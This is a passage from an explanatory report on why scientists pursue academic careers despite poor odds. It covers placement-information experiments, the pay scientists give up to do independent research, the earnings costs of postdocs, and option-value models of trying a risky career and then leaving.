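The table shows how students who received the link differed from the control group, after adjusting for background and initial beliefs. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show which effect sizes are reasonably compatible with the data.

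| Outcome | Difference from control group | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Change in estimate of own chance of a faculty job | −3.8 points | −7.5 to 0 |
| Change in estimate of classmates' chances | −0.9 points | −3.8 to +2.1 |
| Change in attractiveness of a research faculty job (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.29 | +0.07 to +0.51 |
| Started a postdoc | +2.5 points | −6.7 to +11.7 |

Students who received the link lowered their estimates of their own chances by about 6.6 points over the year, compared with about 0.6 points in the control group. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups reduces the gap to 3.8 points. If only the students who visited the site changed their minds, visitors' estimates fell by 6 to 11 points on average.

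Students' average answer about their classmates hardly changed, even though the website gave exactly the figure they had been asked to estimate, the share of a department's graduates who become faculty. Ganguli and colleagues had expected that answer to change more than the one about students' own chances, and they call the result puzzling. Taken literally, it means that students responded to a fact about the market mainly by lowering their opinion of their own prospects.

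The average may hide a correction among the most overoptimistic students. Among the fifth of students who initially rated their classmates' chances highest, the link lowered those estimates by about 11 points. It lowered students' estimates of their own chances by about the same amount among the fifth who initially rated their own chances highest. Both results are imprecise because each fifth contained only about 60 people.

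Faculty jobs came to seem more attractive to students who received the link only in comparison with the control group. Over the year, ratings of research faculty jobs fell in both groups, by about 0.4 in the control group and about 0.2 among students who received the link, so the information seems to have slowed a decline. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that learning how scarce the jobs are may have made them more desirable. Students could plausibly have reacted the opposite way. Sauermann and Roach, who found that older students rated faculty careers lower than newer ones did, thought some might have stopped wanting jobs they no longer expected to get.

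A greater desire for the job could offset the worse odds. In the rule for entering, a student's expected gain from trying depends on p × (S − F), her chance of success multiplied by how much more she values the faculty post than the fallback. If her estimate of p drops from 24 to 20 percent, she will be as keen as before if S − F rises by a fifth.

### The claim about career preferences

In the abstract of the paper's first version, released in July 2020, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that the information had affected students' career preferences but not what they had done two years later. In the published abstract, they dropped the claim about preferences and reported no effect after four years on whether students took a postdoc.

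Most of the earlier claim came from a different message, which the later versions leave out of the analysis. Some students in the individually assigned departments received a link to "Chemists in the Real World", an American Chemical Society page with photographs and profiles of chemists, most of whom work outside universities. A year later, these students found government research jobs more attractive than the control group did. The researchers also asked everyone to imagine three offers: a company research job at $90,000, a postdoc at a top university at $50,000 and a post at a leading teaching college at $70,000. Students who had received the link put their chance of choosing the postdoc about 4 points lower. The placement table had no clear effect on that choice.

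There is only weak evidence that stories about other careers change students' preferences more than statistics do. UMass Amherst quotes the researchers' suggestion that personal testimonials might work better than "abstract numbers". Only about 150 students in the individually assigned departments answered the second survey, and the researchers had split them among three groups, so perhaps 50 had received the profiles. With so few people and so many outcomes to compare, one or two differences could easily be chance. In the later manuscript, the researchers treat this part of the study as a pilot, which seems right.

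Although the profiles gave no odds, they also lowered students' estimates of their own chances of a faculty job by about 6 points. Students may have lowered their estimates because they had become less likely to apply, not because their view of the market had changed.

The 2020 version gives another reason for caution about the placement table. When the researchers combined all the students who received that link, including those assigned individually, its effect on students' estimates of their own chances was no longer statistically significant. If the link did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in nine. The researchers suggested that the information might work better when a whole department receives and discusses it, but the groups were too small to test this.

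### Why the postdoc rate did not move

The simplest explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect a realistic effect. In the original survey, students who thought 10 percentage points more of their classmates would become faculty rated their own likelihood of taking a postdoc about 2 points higher. If beliefs about one's own chances matter to the same degree, a 3.8-point fall in those beliefs should reduce the likelihood of taking a postdoc by less than 1 point. The experiment could not reliably have detected a change much smaller than 13 points. To detect a change of less than 1 point, the researchers would have needed more than 100,000 students, and American universities award only a few thousand chemistry PhDs a year.

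The information was also weak, since many students never opened the link and those who did saw a table once. Even the unadjusted fall of 6.6 points, from an original average of 24 percent, would leave students giving themselves a 17 percent chance, more than three times the true rate. The experiment therefore can't show what students would do if they fully believed the 5 percent figure. By the same rough calculation, correcting the full 19-point error would reduce the share taking postdocs by about 4 points. That would matter, but most of the students who planned a postdoc would still take one.

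This calculation uses a correlation, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. If students who love research persuade themselves that jobs exist, correcting that belief will change their plans less than the correlation implies. If students answer survey questions carelessly, the correlation will understate how much their beliefs matter.

The experiment reached students late for changing their plans. All had already started a PhD, and some were within months of their expected graduation, when they may already have accepted a postdoc. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people this far along have fewer options and find it hard to switch. The experiment therefore mainly shows whether students near the end of their training reconsider their next step, and provides little evidence about whether they would have started a PhD had they known the odds.

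Some students may have had reasons to take a postdoc other than becoming a professor. Ganguli told NEPM that a postdoc can also help someone get a job in industry. The researchers add that people may enjoy the work itself, need a visa, or want to stay near a partner who is also looking for a job. In Sauermann and Roach's 2016 survey, roughly half of postdocs outside the life sciences had not started mainly to get a tenure-track job, so they had no strong reason to change their plans on learning that such jobs are rare.

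Finally, students may want the work or the prestige so much that a few percentage points make no difference. The experiment is consistent with this, but the small sample and weak information would be enough to explain the result even if students cared a lot about the odds. Other evidence is needed to show how strong their preferences are.

### What scientists say they would have done

*Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* reports a survey from the winter of 2024–25 that asked young particle physicists in Europe whether they would have chosen differently had they known how many researchers leave after the PhD. The survey received 804 usable replies. About half the respondents had not known how many leave, but around 80 percent of those who had not been "well aware" of the figures said they would have taken the same path anyway.

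The survey answers probably exaggerate how little the information would have mattered. The organisers recruited mainly through the mailing lists of experiments, laboratories and groups of young researchers, so anyone who had left the field in disappointment was unlikely to receive the survey. Most respondents were PhD students or postdocs, and 89 percent wanted to stay in particle physics, although only 45 percent thought their prospects of doing so were at least okay. People who are still pursuing a career have an obvious motive to say they would choose it again.

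The question is also hypothetical. A physicist four years into a PhD, with friends and a half-finished thesis, can't easily put herself back in the position of a 22-year-old comparing a PhD with a job in software. She now knows she likes the work, which she could only have guessed then.

The remaining 20 percent are still a substantial group. If at least half of the respondents had not been well aware of the figures, at least a tenth of all respondents did not say they would have made the same choice. By the rule for entering, most respondents seem to think they were far enough above the break-even point that the odds didn't matter, while a minority were close to it. If a field informed every applicant, it might lose some of that minority and keep nearly everyone else.

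The UK students in *Nature*'s survey give some evidence that scarcity puts people off. Of the 108 who did not rank academia as their preferred sector, 48 percent said it was too competitive or had too few jobs, and 62 percent said the funding climate was discouraging. Only 24 percent said they were not interested in an academic research career. These students, too, were explaining a preference after the fact and could choose several reasons. A poor job market is an easy reason to give, especially for someone who also doubts her own ability.

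By contrast, the panel survey by Roach and Sauermann suggests that PhD students lose interest in academic careers mainly for reasons other than bad news about jobs. Late in the PhD, students who had lost interest were only 5 points more pessimistic about the job market than those who still wanted an academic career. We would expect a wider gap if bad news were the main reason.

### When information has changed choices

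Information can change how much education people get. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), Robert Jensen found that eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more they would earn by finishing secondary school. At randomly chosen schools, interviewers told the boys what people with different amounts of schooling earned. Over the next four years, those boys completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school on average than boys at the other schools.

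Jensen's experiment was more effective than the chemistry one, probably in part because the interviewers gave the boys the figures directly instead of through a link. The timing probably helped too, since the boys were about to decide whether to continue and hadn't yet put years into either choice.

Jensen's boys also received a different kind of news from the chemists. They learned that school was worth more than they had thought, while the chemists learned that the career they were training for was harder to enter. Ganguli and colleagues note that in earlier experiments of this kind, people typically underestimated the value of education and so got too little of it. Persuading someone to take up a better opportunity may be easier than persuading them to give up a hope they have spent years on. If so, Jensen's result may overstate the effect of showing people placement rates, even if they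 haven't yet applied.

College graduates considering a PhD would be a better group to test. Like Jensen's boys, they have yet to choose, and like the chemists, they would hear bad news. Ganguli and colleagues suggest studying them next. An experiment would have to give them the figures before they apply and then record who enrols, because a survey of PhD students would miss those who decided against one.

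## How much is the wish to do independent research worth to scientists?

Showing chemistry students the placement rates did not detectably reduce the number who took postdocs, possibly because many wanted to do research badly enough to accept the odds. Economists have tried to measure this wish by how much pay scientists will give up to do research.

### What scientists like about science

The taste for science, as Roach and Sauermann (2010) describe it in *A taste for science?*, includes a desire for independence, publication and peer recognition, as well as an interest in basic research, which aims at fundamental insights. A job may offer some of these without the others. For example, a company chemist may publish regularly but work only on problems her managers choose. A professor can choose her own problems, but may get little recognition if few of her peers are interested in them.

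Independence ranks high when students say what they want from a career. *Professional development and career-preparedness experiences of STEM Ph.D. students* reports a survey in which PhD students and recent graduates picked the three things they valued most from a list of twelve. About 62 percent chose autonomy, 60 percent challenge and 57 percent altruism. In *Becoming Biomedical Faculty*, an interview study of scientists who had become faculty, 28 people mentioned freedom, meaning both choosing their own projects and working without close supervision. One said "You get to be the boss" but added that you have to convince someone to pay for the work.

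Scientists who turn down a higher salary for the freedom to do independent research give stronger evidence that they value it than those who only tell an interviewer so, which requires no sacrifice.

### Why comparing salaries misleads

The obvious way to estimate this compensating differential is to compare pay in jobs that let scientists publish with pay in jobs that don't. If scientists value publishing, jobs that allow it should pay less.

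Comparing different scientists' salaries can hide what they give up for freedom, because more able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Suppose a very able chemist could earn $120,000 at a secretive company or $100,000 at one that lets her publish, while an average chemist could earn $90,000 or $75,000. Each would have to give up a sixth of her pay to publish. But if the able chemist chooses to publish and the average one chooses the higher salary, the one who publishes earns $10,000 more, and scientific freedom appears to cost nothing.

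There are good reasons to expect this pattern. In *Scientific workforce*, teaching materials for an MIT economics course, Williams (2015) points out that most of the rewards in science go to the few people who do best, so the freedom to do science is worth more to abler researchers. They can also better afford a pay cut, and companies that employ them have more reason to adopt scientific ways of working.

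Freedom may also make scientists more productive, and they may be able to bargain for a share of the gain. In the model that Williams sets out, the difference between what the same person would earn with and without scientific freedom is

g × (s × b − a).

Here g is the scientist's ability, b is how much freedom adds to her value to the company, s is the share of that gain she receives, and a is how much she values the freedom itself. Both b and a are per unit of ability. If g is 1, and she values freedom at $25,000 a year and receives $5,000 of the company's gain, she will earn $20,000 less than she would without freedom, so an economist who sees only the difference in pay will underestimate how much she values freedom.

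### Several offers to the same biologist

The economist Scott Stern avoided the ability problem in a 2004 study. Scientists looking for their first long-term job often receive several offers before accepting one. The offers go to the same person at the same time, so differences between them can't come from differences in ability.

As Williams explains, Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre and looking for long-term work. His main sample contained 164 job offers to 66 people. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing, and whether the biologist could continue her postdoctoral research there.

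When Stern compared offers across different people, jobs that allowed more science paid slightly more, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. When he compared offers to the same person, those jobs paid about 17 percent less (a coefficient of −0.19 on log salary). The result was similar when he left out academic jobs, so the gap isn't simply due to universities paying less than companies. Offers that let a biologist choose her own projects, or that came with high-quality research colleagues, also paid less.

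The method assumes that employers were equally serious about all their offers. If companies that allowed publishing made low offers to people they didn't much want, the discount would be spurious. Stern checked this by comparing the offers people accepted with those they rejected, and found them similar. His survey asked about many other attractions of science-oriented jobs, but he could not rule out that it missed some.

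The more important doubt is whether biologists accept the lower pay because they enjoy science. Williams notes that they may want publications to show to future employers. In that case they are giving up salary now partly to earn more later, and Stern's discount would overstate how much they enjoy science for its own sake.

The sample was also small and unusual. All 66 biologists had already chosen a postdoc over an immediate job in industry, so they probably cared more about research than the average person with a PhD.

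### Not every scientist would pay

*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied a broader group of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD students about to look for jobs. Almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the research, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in how much they let researchers publish. The difference between a person's answers is the extra pay they would require to give up publishing. Unlike Stern's method, which gives only an average, this one gives a figure for each person. Its weakness is that nobody in the survey had to turn down a real salary.

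A few of the life scientists seemed to see publishing as a burden. Others valued it for various reasons, such as advancing science or moving to a better-paid job. These reasons help to predict how much extra pay someone would want to give up publishing, so the survey supports the suspicion that some of Stern's discount is an investment. In the 2014 study, students put a higher price on publishing if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society, and a lower one if they cared about money. Those who considered themselves very able also put a higher price on it, but they expected higher salaries even at companies that let them publish, as in the example of the two chemists.

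The studies' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. If a third of scientists would give up no salary to publish and the rest would give up 30 percent, the average is 20 percent, close to Stern's figure. The pay cut in the market also depends on how many jobs allow publishing. If few companies allow it, they can fill their jobs with enthusiasts who will accept a large cut. The cut should be smaller if most companies allow it, because they will have to hire people who care less about publishing.

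People with a weak taste for science tend to leave universities. Roach and Sauermann's *A taste for science?* surveyed more than 400 PhD students and found that those who preferred industry had less taste for science than those who preferred academia. The students who preferred industry also cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a finished product. Sauermann and Roach's 2011 working paper, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that students who wanted industry careers cared particularly little about publishing. The people who compete for faculty posts therefore probably value scientific freedom more than the average PhD does.

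The wish to publish is only one part of the taste for science, however. A chemist who would give up publishing without extra pay might still want a large raise to let someone else choose her research problems.

### Students who change their minds

The taste for science can also weaken during a PhD. The best evidence is a panel survey in which Roach and Sauermann asked 854 students at 39 American universities, in 2010 and again in 2013, how attractive they found a research career as university faculty, "putting job availability aside". Students who answered "attractive" or "extremely attractive" counted as interested.

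Early in the PhD, 80 percent of students were interested in a faculty career. Three years later, 55 percent of the whole group were still interested and 25 percent had lost interest. Another 5 percent had become interested, and 15 percent were not interested at either time. Among those who lost interest, the average rating of a faculty career fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Interest differed by field. In physics, 92 percent began interested and 66 percent remained so. In chemistry, only 60 percent began interested and half of them lost interest, while about a third of all the chemists were uninterested throughout.

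The table compares the students who kept their interest with those who lost it.

| Answer | Kept interest: early | Kept interest: later | Lost interest: early | Lost interest: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that a PhD in their field can find a research faculty job | 49% | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| Think research funding is readily available | 38% | 15% | 36% | 15% |
| Interested in basic research | 92% | 92% | 87% | 53% |
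| Consider freedom to choose projects important | 92% | 88% | 86% | 61% |
| Interested in commercialising research | 42% | 38% | 44% | 55% |
| Consider income important | 79% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rating of own research ability (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Students who lost interest and students who kept it both became much more pessimistic about jobs and funding, by similar amounts. The groups differed in that many of the students who lost interest also came to care less about basic research and freedom. Their opinion of their own ability stayed the same, while students who kept their interest came to think better of theirs. The number of papers a student had published made no clear difference.

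Roach and Sauermann then considered these changes together, along with background factors such as field and nationality. Each one-step fall in interest in basic research, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that a student would lose interest in a faculty career rather than keep it. A one-step fall in the importance of freedom raised those odds by about half. A 20-point fall in a student's estimate of the chance of finding a faculty job raised them by only about 14 percent, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about a third.

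Almost 40 percent of students who had first called a faculty career "attractive" lost interest, compared with 22 percent of those who had called it "extremely attractive". Changing expectations about jobs did not clearly predict who lost interest in either group. But the groups were small (335 and 240 students), so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, and bad news about jobs might still have discouraged the students who were less interested at first.

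Roach and Sauermann told students to disregard job availability when answering, so a student who still wanted to be a professor but had given up because of the odds would count as interested. The survey therefore shows that scarcity seldom makes the job itself less appealing, but not how often it makes people stop pursuing a job they would like.

Some students probably lose interest because they learn what a professor's job involves. Nathan Vanderford, a cancer biologist at the University of Kentucky who has studied PhD careers, told Inside Higher Ed that trainees come to realise the job includes chasing grants and dealing with bureaucracy as well as the research they love.

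### How many hopes are disappointed

Because of these changes of mind, comparing the number of graduates with the number of faculty posts overstates how many people fail to get what they wanted. About 5 of every 100 chemistry PhDs get a research-university post, but in the panel survey, only 38 percent of chemists were interested in a research faculty career near the end of the PhD. If all 5 posts go to people who want one, 33 of the 95 without a post have missed a career they still found attractive. These figures are approximate because the panel included only 107 chemists.

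Even 33 may be too many, since a person can like more than one career. Roach told Inside Higher Ed that more than half of the students who remained drawn to academia were also interested in industry. Someone who likes both may be only slightly disappointed to work in a company laboratory.

Scientists who take a postdoc don't always want a faculty post. In *From goal to outcome*, which follows biomedical PhD graduates from 1997 to 2021, 76 percent did a postdoc, but only 31 percent were aiming for a career in academic research when they defended their thesis.

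Students' hopes at the beginning matter more for explaining why they start a PhD, and many more were interested then. But students can find a career attractive without enrolling in order to get it. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 71 percent of UK students chose continuing in research as a reason for enrolling, compared with 41 percent who chose an academic career. Fawcett also reports that 67 percent cited personal interest in their subject, 26 percent a scholarship, 15 percent a wish for a job that requires a PhD, and 11 percent a wish for a non-academic career.

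A student who enrols to do research on her favourite subject gets what she wants straight away, although she may want a faculty post later.

### What a postdoc costs

The years of research after a PhD are expensive, even if enjoyable. *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) analysed national survey data on 10,402 people who earned American biomedical PhDs between 1980 and 2010. It included only fields in which most graduates do a postdoc, so that few people in the sample would have taken one merely because they couldn't find another job.

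In the first four years after the PhD, median pay in 2013 dollars was $44,724 for people who started in a postdoc, about 39 percent less than the $73,662 for those who went directly into other work. Ten years after the PhD, the predicted salaries of those who had started in a postdoc were still about $12,000 a year lower than those of similar people who had skipped it.

Over the first 15 years, former postdocs in industry earned about $240,000, or 21 percent, less in total than colleagues who had never done a postdoc. The loss was about $161,000 in government and non-profit jobs and $128,000 in academic research jobs off the tenure track, or 17 percent in each case. These amounts are discounted, so they give less weight to money earned later.

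In return, former postdocs had a better chance of doing research. Ten years after the PhD, 72 percent were doing some research, compared with 45 percent of people who had skipped the postdoc. About 27 percent of employed former postdocs had a tenured or tenure-track research post, but only 21 percent of those who graduated from 2001 to 2003 did. Some of the difference between former postdocs and people who skipped the postdoc must arise because people who love research are more likely to take one.

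Postdocs are linked to lower later earnings in other fields too. Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, used the same national surveys to trace the careers of 135,599 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Each additional postdoc year was associated with about $3,730 less in average annual earnings over the 30 years after the PhD, or roughly $112,000 in total without discounting. *Postdoctoral employment and future non-academic career prospects* also found that, in most subjects, people who did postdocs before leaving academia earned less afterwards.

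Cheng suggests that people accept this cost partly because a postdoc lets them stay in intensive research. Forty-two percent of postdocs spent more time on basic research than on any other activity, compared with 22 percent of people in tenure-track jobs and 2 percent of those in industry. Someone who mainly wants to do basic research may therefore do more of it as a postdoc than as a professor, though with less freedom to choose the topic.

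The earnings loss overstates what scientists willingly give up to do research. In *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, Diethorn and Marschke (2023) found that former biomedical postdocs in industry earned 16 percent less than colleagues without postdoc training. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10 percent of former postdocs in industry do. Most of the others had spent years practising skills that their later jobs didn't require, while their colleagues had been learning to manage projects or develop products. Diethorn and Marschke found no sign that the former postdocs were accepting lower pay for more pleasant work.

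A scientist gives up pay during a postdoc, perhaps in exchange for work she enjoys, but she gets nothing in return for the lower salary she later earns in industry. If she didn't foresee the lower salary, we can't use it to measure how much she values research. Many scientists may not have foreseen it, since students know so little about placement rates.

### Does the taste cover the cost?

The biologists Stern studied were offered about 20 percent less for jobs with more science, while Kahn and Ginther's postdocs earned 39 percent less than people who went directly into other work. A taste for science as strong as Stern measured would therefore explain about half of the postdocs' pay cut. The rest must have other causes, such as hope of a faculty post, a visa, or a stronger taste for science than Stern's biologists had on average.

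The comparison is rough. A postdoc may offer more science than even the most scientific company job, which would make it worth a larger pay cut. But postdocs usually work in someone else's laboratory, and often on that person's problems, so they get less independence than people say they want.

The rule for entering shows how much the decision depends on enjoying the training. In the earlier example, the alternative career was worth 100, the fallback 95, and the attempt cost 10. Suppose a faculty post pays the same as the alternative and is better only because of its scientific freedom. Someone who would accept 80 with freedom in place of 100 without it values the post, by the same ratio, at 125. She should then try for it only if her chance is at least 50 percent. A typical student's chance is lower than that on any plausible reading of the placement rates.

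If she enjoys research enough to make up for the pay she gives up during training, the break-even chance falls to 17 percent. If that enjoyment is worth 5 more than the lost pay, she should enter even with no chance of a faculty post. A moderate taste for science can therefore justify poor odds, but mainly by making the PhD and postdoc worthwhile in themselves. For the value of the faculty post alone to justify 5 percent odds, she would have to be one of the few who would turn down almost any salary to stay in science, or want the post for other reasons, such as prestige or job security.

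### Did the taste come first?

A strong taste for science can't explain why someone started a PhD unless she had it beforehand. She might have acquired it in graduate school, from supervisors and classmates who admire independent research. She might also stress her love of research later because it is a more comfortable explanation for low pay and poor prospects than having misjudged the odds.

The panel survey gives little support to the idea that PhD programmes steadily strengthen the wish to do independent research. Among students who stayed interested in a faculty career, the share interested in basic research was 92 percent in both rounds, and the share who valued freedom highly fell slightly. Among those who lost interest in a faculty career, both shares fell sharply. But the students were already in their first or second year at the first round, and they could have developed the wish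 in their first months or while working in a laboratory as undergraduates.

The survey fits better with the idea that people justify their decisions afterward. A student who decides against academia for some other reason may tell herself that she never cared much about choosing her own projects. Her lack of interest would then look like the cause of her decision when it was actually a result. Roach and Sauermann say that they cannot rule this out. Similarly, a student who stays could convince herself that she always cared a lot about choosing her projects. *Nature*'s respondents were also explaining a decision they had already made.

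Stern's evidence is harder to dismiss as self-justification, because salary offers don't depend on how biologists explain their choices. But he studied people who had finished both a PhD and a postdoc, so he couldn't tell whether they would have accepted the same pay cut at 22. If they learned to value science that highly only during their training, this preference would help explain why they stayed in research but not why they started.

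## When is it reasonable to start a career that will probably not work out?

A student who knows the odds and has only a moderate taste for science can still be right to start a PhD, provided she can find out early whether she is likely to succeed and can leave without losing much if she isn't. The rule for entering does not account for this option.

### Job shopping

In 1978 the economist William Johnson published "A Theory of Job Shopping", a model of young workers who try one occupation, see how well they do, and then stay or move. *Notes on "A Theory of Job Shopping"* (Heckman, 2023) sets out the simplest form of the model, with two occupations and two periods. A worker's pay depends partly on general ability, which counts in both occupations, and partly on how well he fits the one he is in. He knows neither in advance. Average pay is the same in both occupations but varies more from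 person to person in one of them, and moving between them costs nothing.

A worker who can change occupations after the first of two periods should start in the one where pay varies more. If he does well there, he can stay and earn high pay in both periods, and if he does badly, he can leave after only one period of low pay.

Suppose each occupation pays 100 per period on average, with a standard deviation of 10 in the safe one and 40 in the risky one, and that doing badly in one says nothing about the other. A worker who could never move would expect 200 in total from either. If he can move, he expects

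200 + 0.4 × σ × (1 − k),

where σ is the standard deviation of pay in the occupation he tries first, and k is how far each point of disappointment there lowers the pay he can expect in the other. (The 0.4 assumes that pay follows a bell curve.) Here k is zero, so he expects 216 if he starts in the risky occupation and 204 if he starts in the safe one.

If k is 0.5, the gain from starting in the risky occupation falls from 16 to 8. A student who does badly at research because she is weak at solving technical problems may also do badly in a company laboratory. If she does badly because she hates spending years on one question, she may do very well elsewhere, and she will have lost less by trying research.

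Robert Miller's 1984 model of occupational choice deals with longer working lives. *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Dillon and Stanton, 2017) credits Miller with the first estimates of a model in which people try jobs in the best order, as in a "multi-armed bandit" problem. The name refers to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each play may win money and also gives information about that machine, so a machine that looks slightly worse than the others can be worth playing in case it is much better. The information is worth most when many plays remain, so people should try risky occupations while they are young. Heckman notes that Miller ignored general ability and looked only at how people learn their fit with each occupation.

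Johnson's result doesn't apply directly to science, because PhD students and postdocs earn less than they could elsewhere. For them, the chance to learn and leave has to be worth more than the pay they give up.

### A two-stage example

Suppose a student assigns a value of 100 to a company job, 240 to a faculty post, and 95 to the career she would have if she tried for a faculty post and didn't get one. She subtracts 10 for the full training, including 2 for the first two years. She starts with a 5 percent chance of a faculty post. After two years she gets a signal of her prospects, such as the results of her first research project. One student in four gets a good signal, and her chance rises to 20 percent. For the other three, it falls to practically zero.

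If she had to complete the training whatever happened, starting would be worth

0.05 × 240 + 0.95 × 95 − 10 = 92.25,

so she should take the company job. Now suppose she can leave after the signal. With good news she continues, and her prospects are worth

0.20 × 240 + 0.80 × 95 − 10 = 114.

With bad news she leaves for the company job, having lost 2, and ends up with 98. Before she knows which it will be, starting is worth

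0.25 × 114 + 0.75 × 98 = 102.

She should now start, although she still has only a 5 percent chance of becoming a professor. The option to leave is worth 9.75, the difference between 102 and 92.25. All of that value comes from the students who get bad news and leave, because each of them saves 8 in further training and avoids a fallback worth 5 less than the company job.

Four in five of the students who continue will also fail to get a faculty post. They end up with 85, much less than if they had never started, and may well regret it. Their regret wouldn't show that they had misjudged the odds or chosen badly.

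The advantage is small, so one unfavourable change can remove it. Each row of the table shows the example with one change. The student should start only if the value is above 100.

| Change | Value of starting |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| She cannot leave early | 92.25 |
| The signal comes after six years, when training has cost 6 | 99 |
| A longer postdoc adds 10 to the cost of continuing | 99.5 |
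| The fallback after missing a faculty post is worth 80 | 99 |
| The job she can get after leaving early is worth 97 | 99.75 |
| The signal is weak: her chance becomes 8 percent or 2 percent, equally often | 98 |

With the weak signal, even a student who got good news should leave, so nobody would have a reason to start. A student who enjoyed research more than this one could still have a reason to start under some of these changes.

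### People who try and then leave

Economists have estimated the value of being able to leave in other settings. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* (2012), Stange used the college transcripts of American men to build a model in which students learn about their academic ability from their grades. He then simulated requiring them to commit to a fixed amount of college before enrolling. In the model, the average high-school graduate would have paid $14,900, in 1992 dollars, to be able to decide along the way instead. That was 14 percent of the total value of being able to go to college, and 32 percent for people who were close to not enrolling.

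The option helps explain why 28 percent of male high-school graduates start college and leave before finishing the fourth year, even though men with one to three years of college earn hardly more over their lives than men with none. Stange argues that many were right to enrol because they might have found that they could finish. About 60 percent of the option's value came from what students learned in their first year. But a PhD student may wait years to learn whether her research has worked, while college students get grades every term.

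Self-employment is closer to a scientific career, because most people who try it could earn more, at least at first, by working for someone else. Dillon and Stanton followed just under 7,000 American men and found that a quarter of those who became self-employed were back in paid work after one year, and 40 percent within five. They estimated that, compared with choosing paid work, the average 30-year-old who became self-employed would earn 6.6 percent less over his life, after tax, if he could never switch back, but 0.8 percent more if he could. The financial gain from trying self-employment fell with age, mostly after 50, when people have few working years left to use what they learn.

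Gustavo Manso, a finance professor at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from the careers of 5,415 Americans. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, almost 52 percent of periods of self-employment in his data lasted less than two years, and people whose businesses failed went on to earn almost as much as similar people who had never tried. "You don't need to be crazy to be entrepreneurial," Manso told Fortune (2016). He matched people on recorded characteristics, so some of the result could reflect differences in ability or drive that the survey didn't measure.

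A student who leaves a PhD after two years is in much the same position as Manso's entrepreneurs, but a scientist who leaves after a postdoc is not, because former postdocs earn less in industry.

People who finish their training have some protection if their career doesn't work out. *The Option Value of Human Capital* points out that college graduates can take jobs that don't require a degree, which makes them less likely to end up among the lowest earners. A chemist with a PhD can likewise take a job that doesn't require one. That limits how badly things can go, but she can't get back the years she spent training.

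### Postdocs who want something else

For some scientists, a postdoc is useful even if it never leads to a faculty post, partly because of US immigration law. The United States limits the number of new H-1B work visas each year, but MIT's *Perspectives and Insights on U.S. Work Visas from an Immigration Attorney* (2026) explains that some employers are exempt and can apply at any time. These include universities, their affiliated research institutes and hospitals, non-profit research organisations and government research bodies. The exemption depends on the employer, so a foreign postdoc who later moves to a company will normally be subject to the limit.

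Sauermann and Roach surveyed 5,928 PhD students and found that foreign students who were unsure whether to stay in the United States were more likely to plan a postdoc than those who intended to leave, perhaps because a postdoc kept their options open.

In the same survey, 78 percent of students in the biological and life sciences, and 42 percent in other fields, also believed that a PhD-level research job in industry required at least a year of postdoc training. More than a third of those planning a postdoc did not give a research faculty job their highest rating. Ganguli and colleagues add that many government employers value postdoc training too.

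If these students are right, someone who does a postdoc and then joins a drug company has followed her plan. But Sauermann and Roach found little evidence on whether a postdoc helps people outside academia, and judging by later pay figures, industry doesn't seem to reward it much. Some students who take a postdoc to get into industry may therefore be misjudging its value there, rather than their chances of a faculty job.

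Others take a postdoc because they have difficulty finding another job. This was the most common reason among postdocs who hadn't planned one three years earlier. Their alternative is unemployment or a job they don't want, so even a poorly paid postdoc is easy to justify.

### The pull of a rare, large prize

The calculations so far assume that a student cares only about the average value of her prospects. Some people may also be drawn to a small chance of very large success. Suppose one career is worth either 80 or 120, with equal chances, and another has a 5 percent chance of being worth 187 and is otherwise worth about 95. Both are worth 100 on average and have the same variance, the usual measure of risk. The second is far more skewed, meaning that a few people do much better than everyone else. A person who prefers it may be attracted by the large prize, or by a worst outcome of about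 95 instead of 80.

Professional tennis is a good place to look for a preference for skewed earnings, where a few people earn far more than the rest, because almost half the prize money goes to one percent of the players and rankings show how good each player is from an early age. In *Career lotto?*, Grove, Jetter and Papps (2021) used the rankings to estimate how much each young player could expect to earn, and how widely that might vary, at the time of deciding whether to continue. Players were more likely to continue when their possible earnings were more skewed, even after accounting for the average and variance of those earnings. The researchers estimate that if tennis earnings were only as skewed as those in the overall US labour market, male players would be 7.2 percent less likely to continue and female players 2.6 percent less likely.

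The working paper *Career Lotto* (2018) uses data on 7,242 male and 6,205 female players born between 1977 and 1986. The researchers compared the same player in different years, so a fixed advantage such as natural talent or a rich family could not produce the result. Among males aged 14 to 19, a 10 percent rise in skewness went with a 2.3 percent higher likelihood of still playing the next year, compared with only about 0.1 percent among men in their twenties. Players may grow more realistic with age, or those most attracted to long shots may already have left.

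Students also seem to follow conspicuous successes. Choi, Lou and Mukherjee (2026), in *Superstar Firms and College Major Choice*, found that after a few companies in an industry do extraordinarily well, many more students choose related subjects. These students earn less when they enter the job market, and some of the harm lasts for decades. *The Effect of Superstar Firms on College Major Choice* (2018), an earlier draft, reports that when the spread of share returns in an industry became one standard deviation more skewed, the number of graduates in related subjects rose by about 10 percent and starting pay in the industry fell by 1.1 percent. The number of entry-level jobs didn't change detectably, so more graduates were competing for about the same number of openings.

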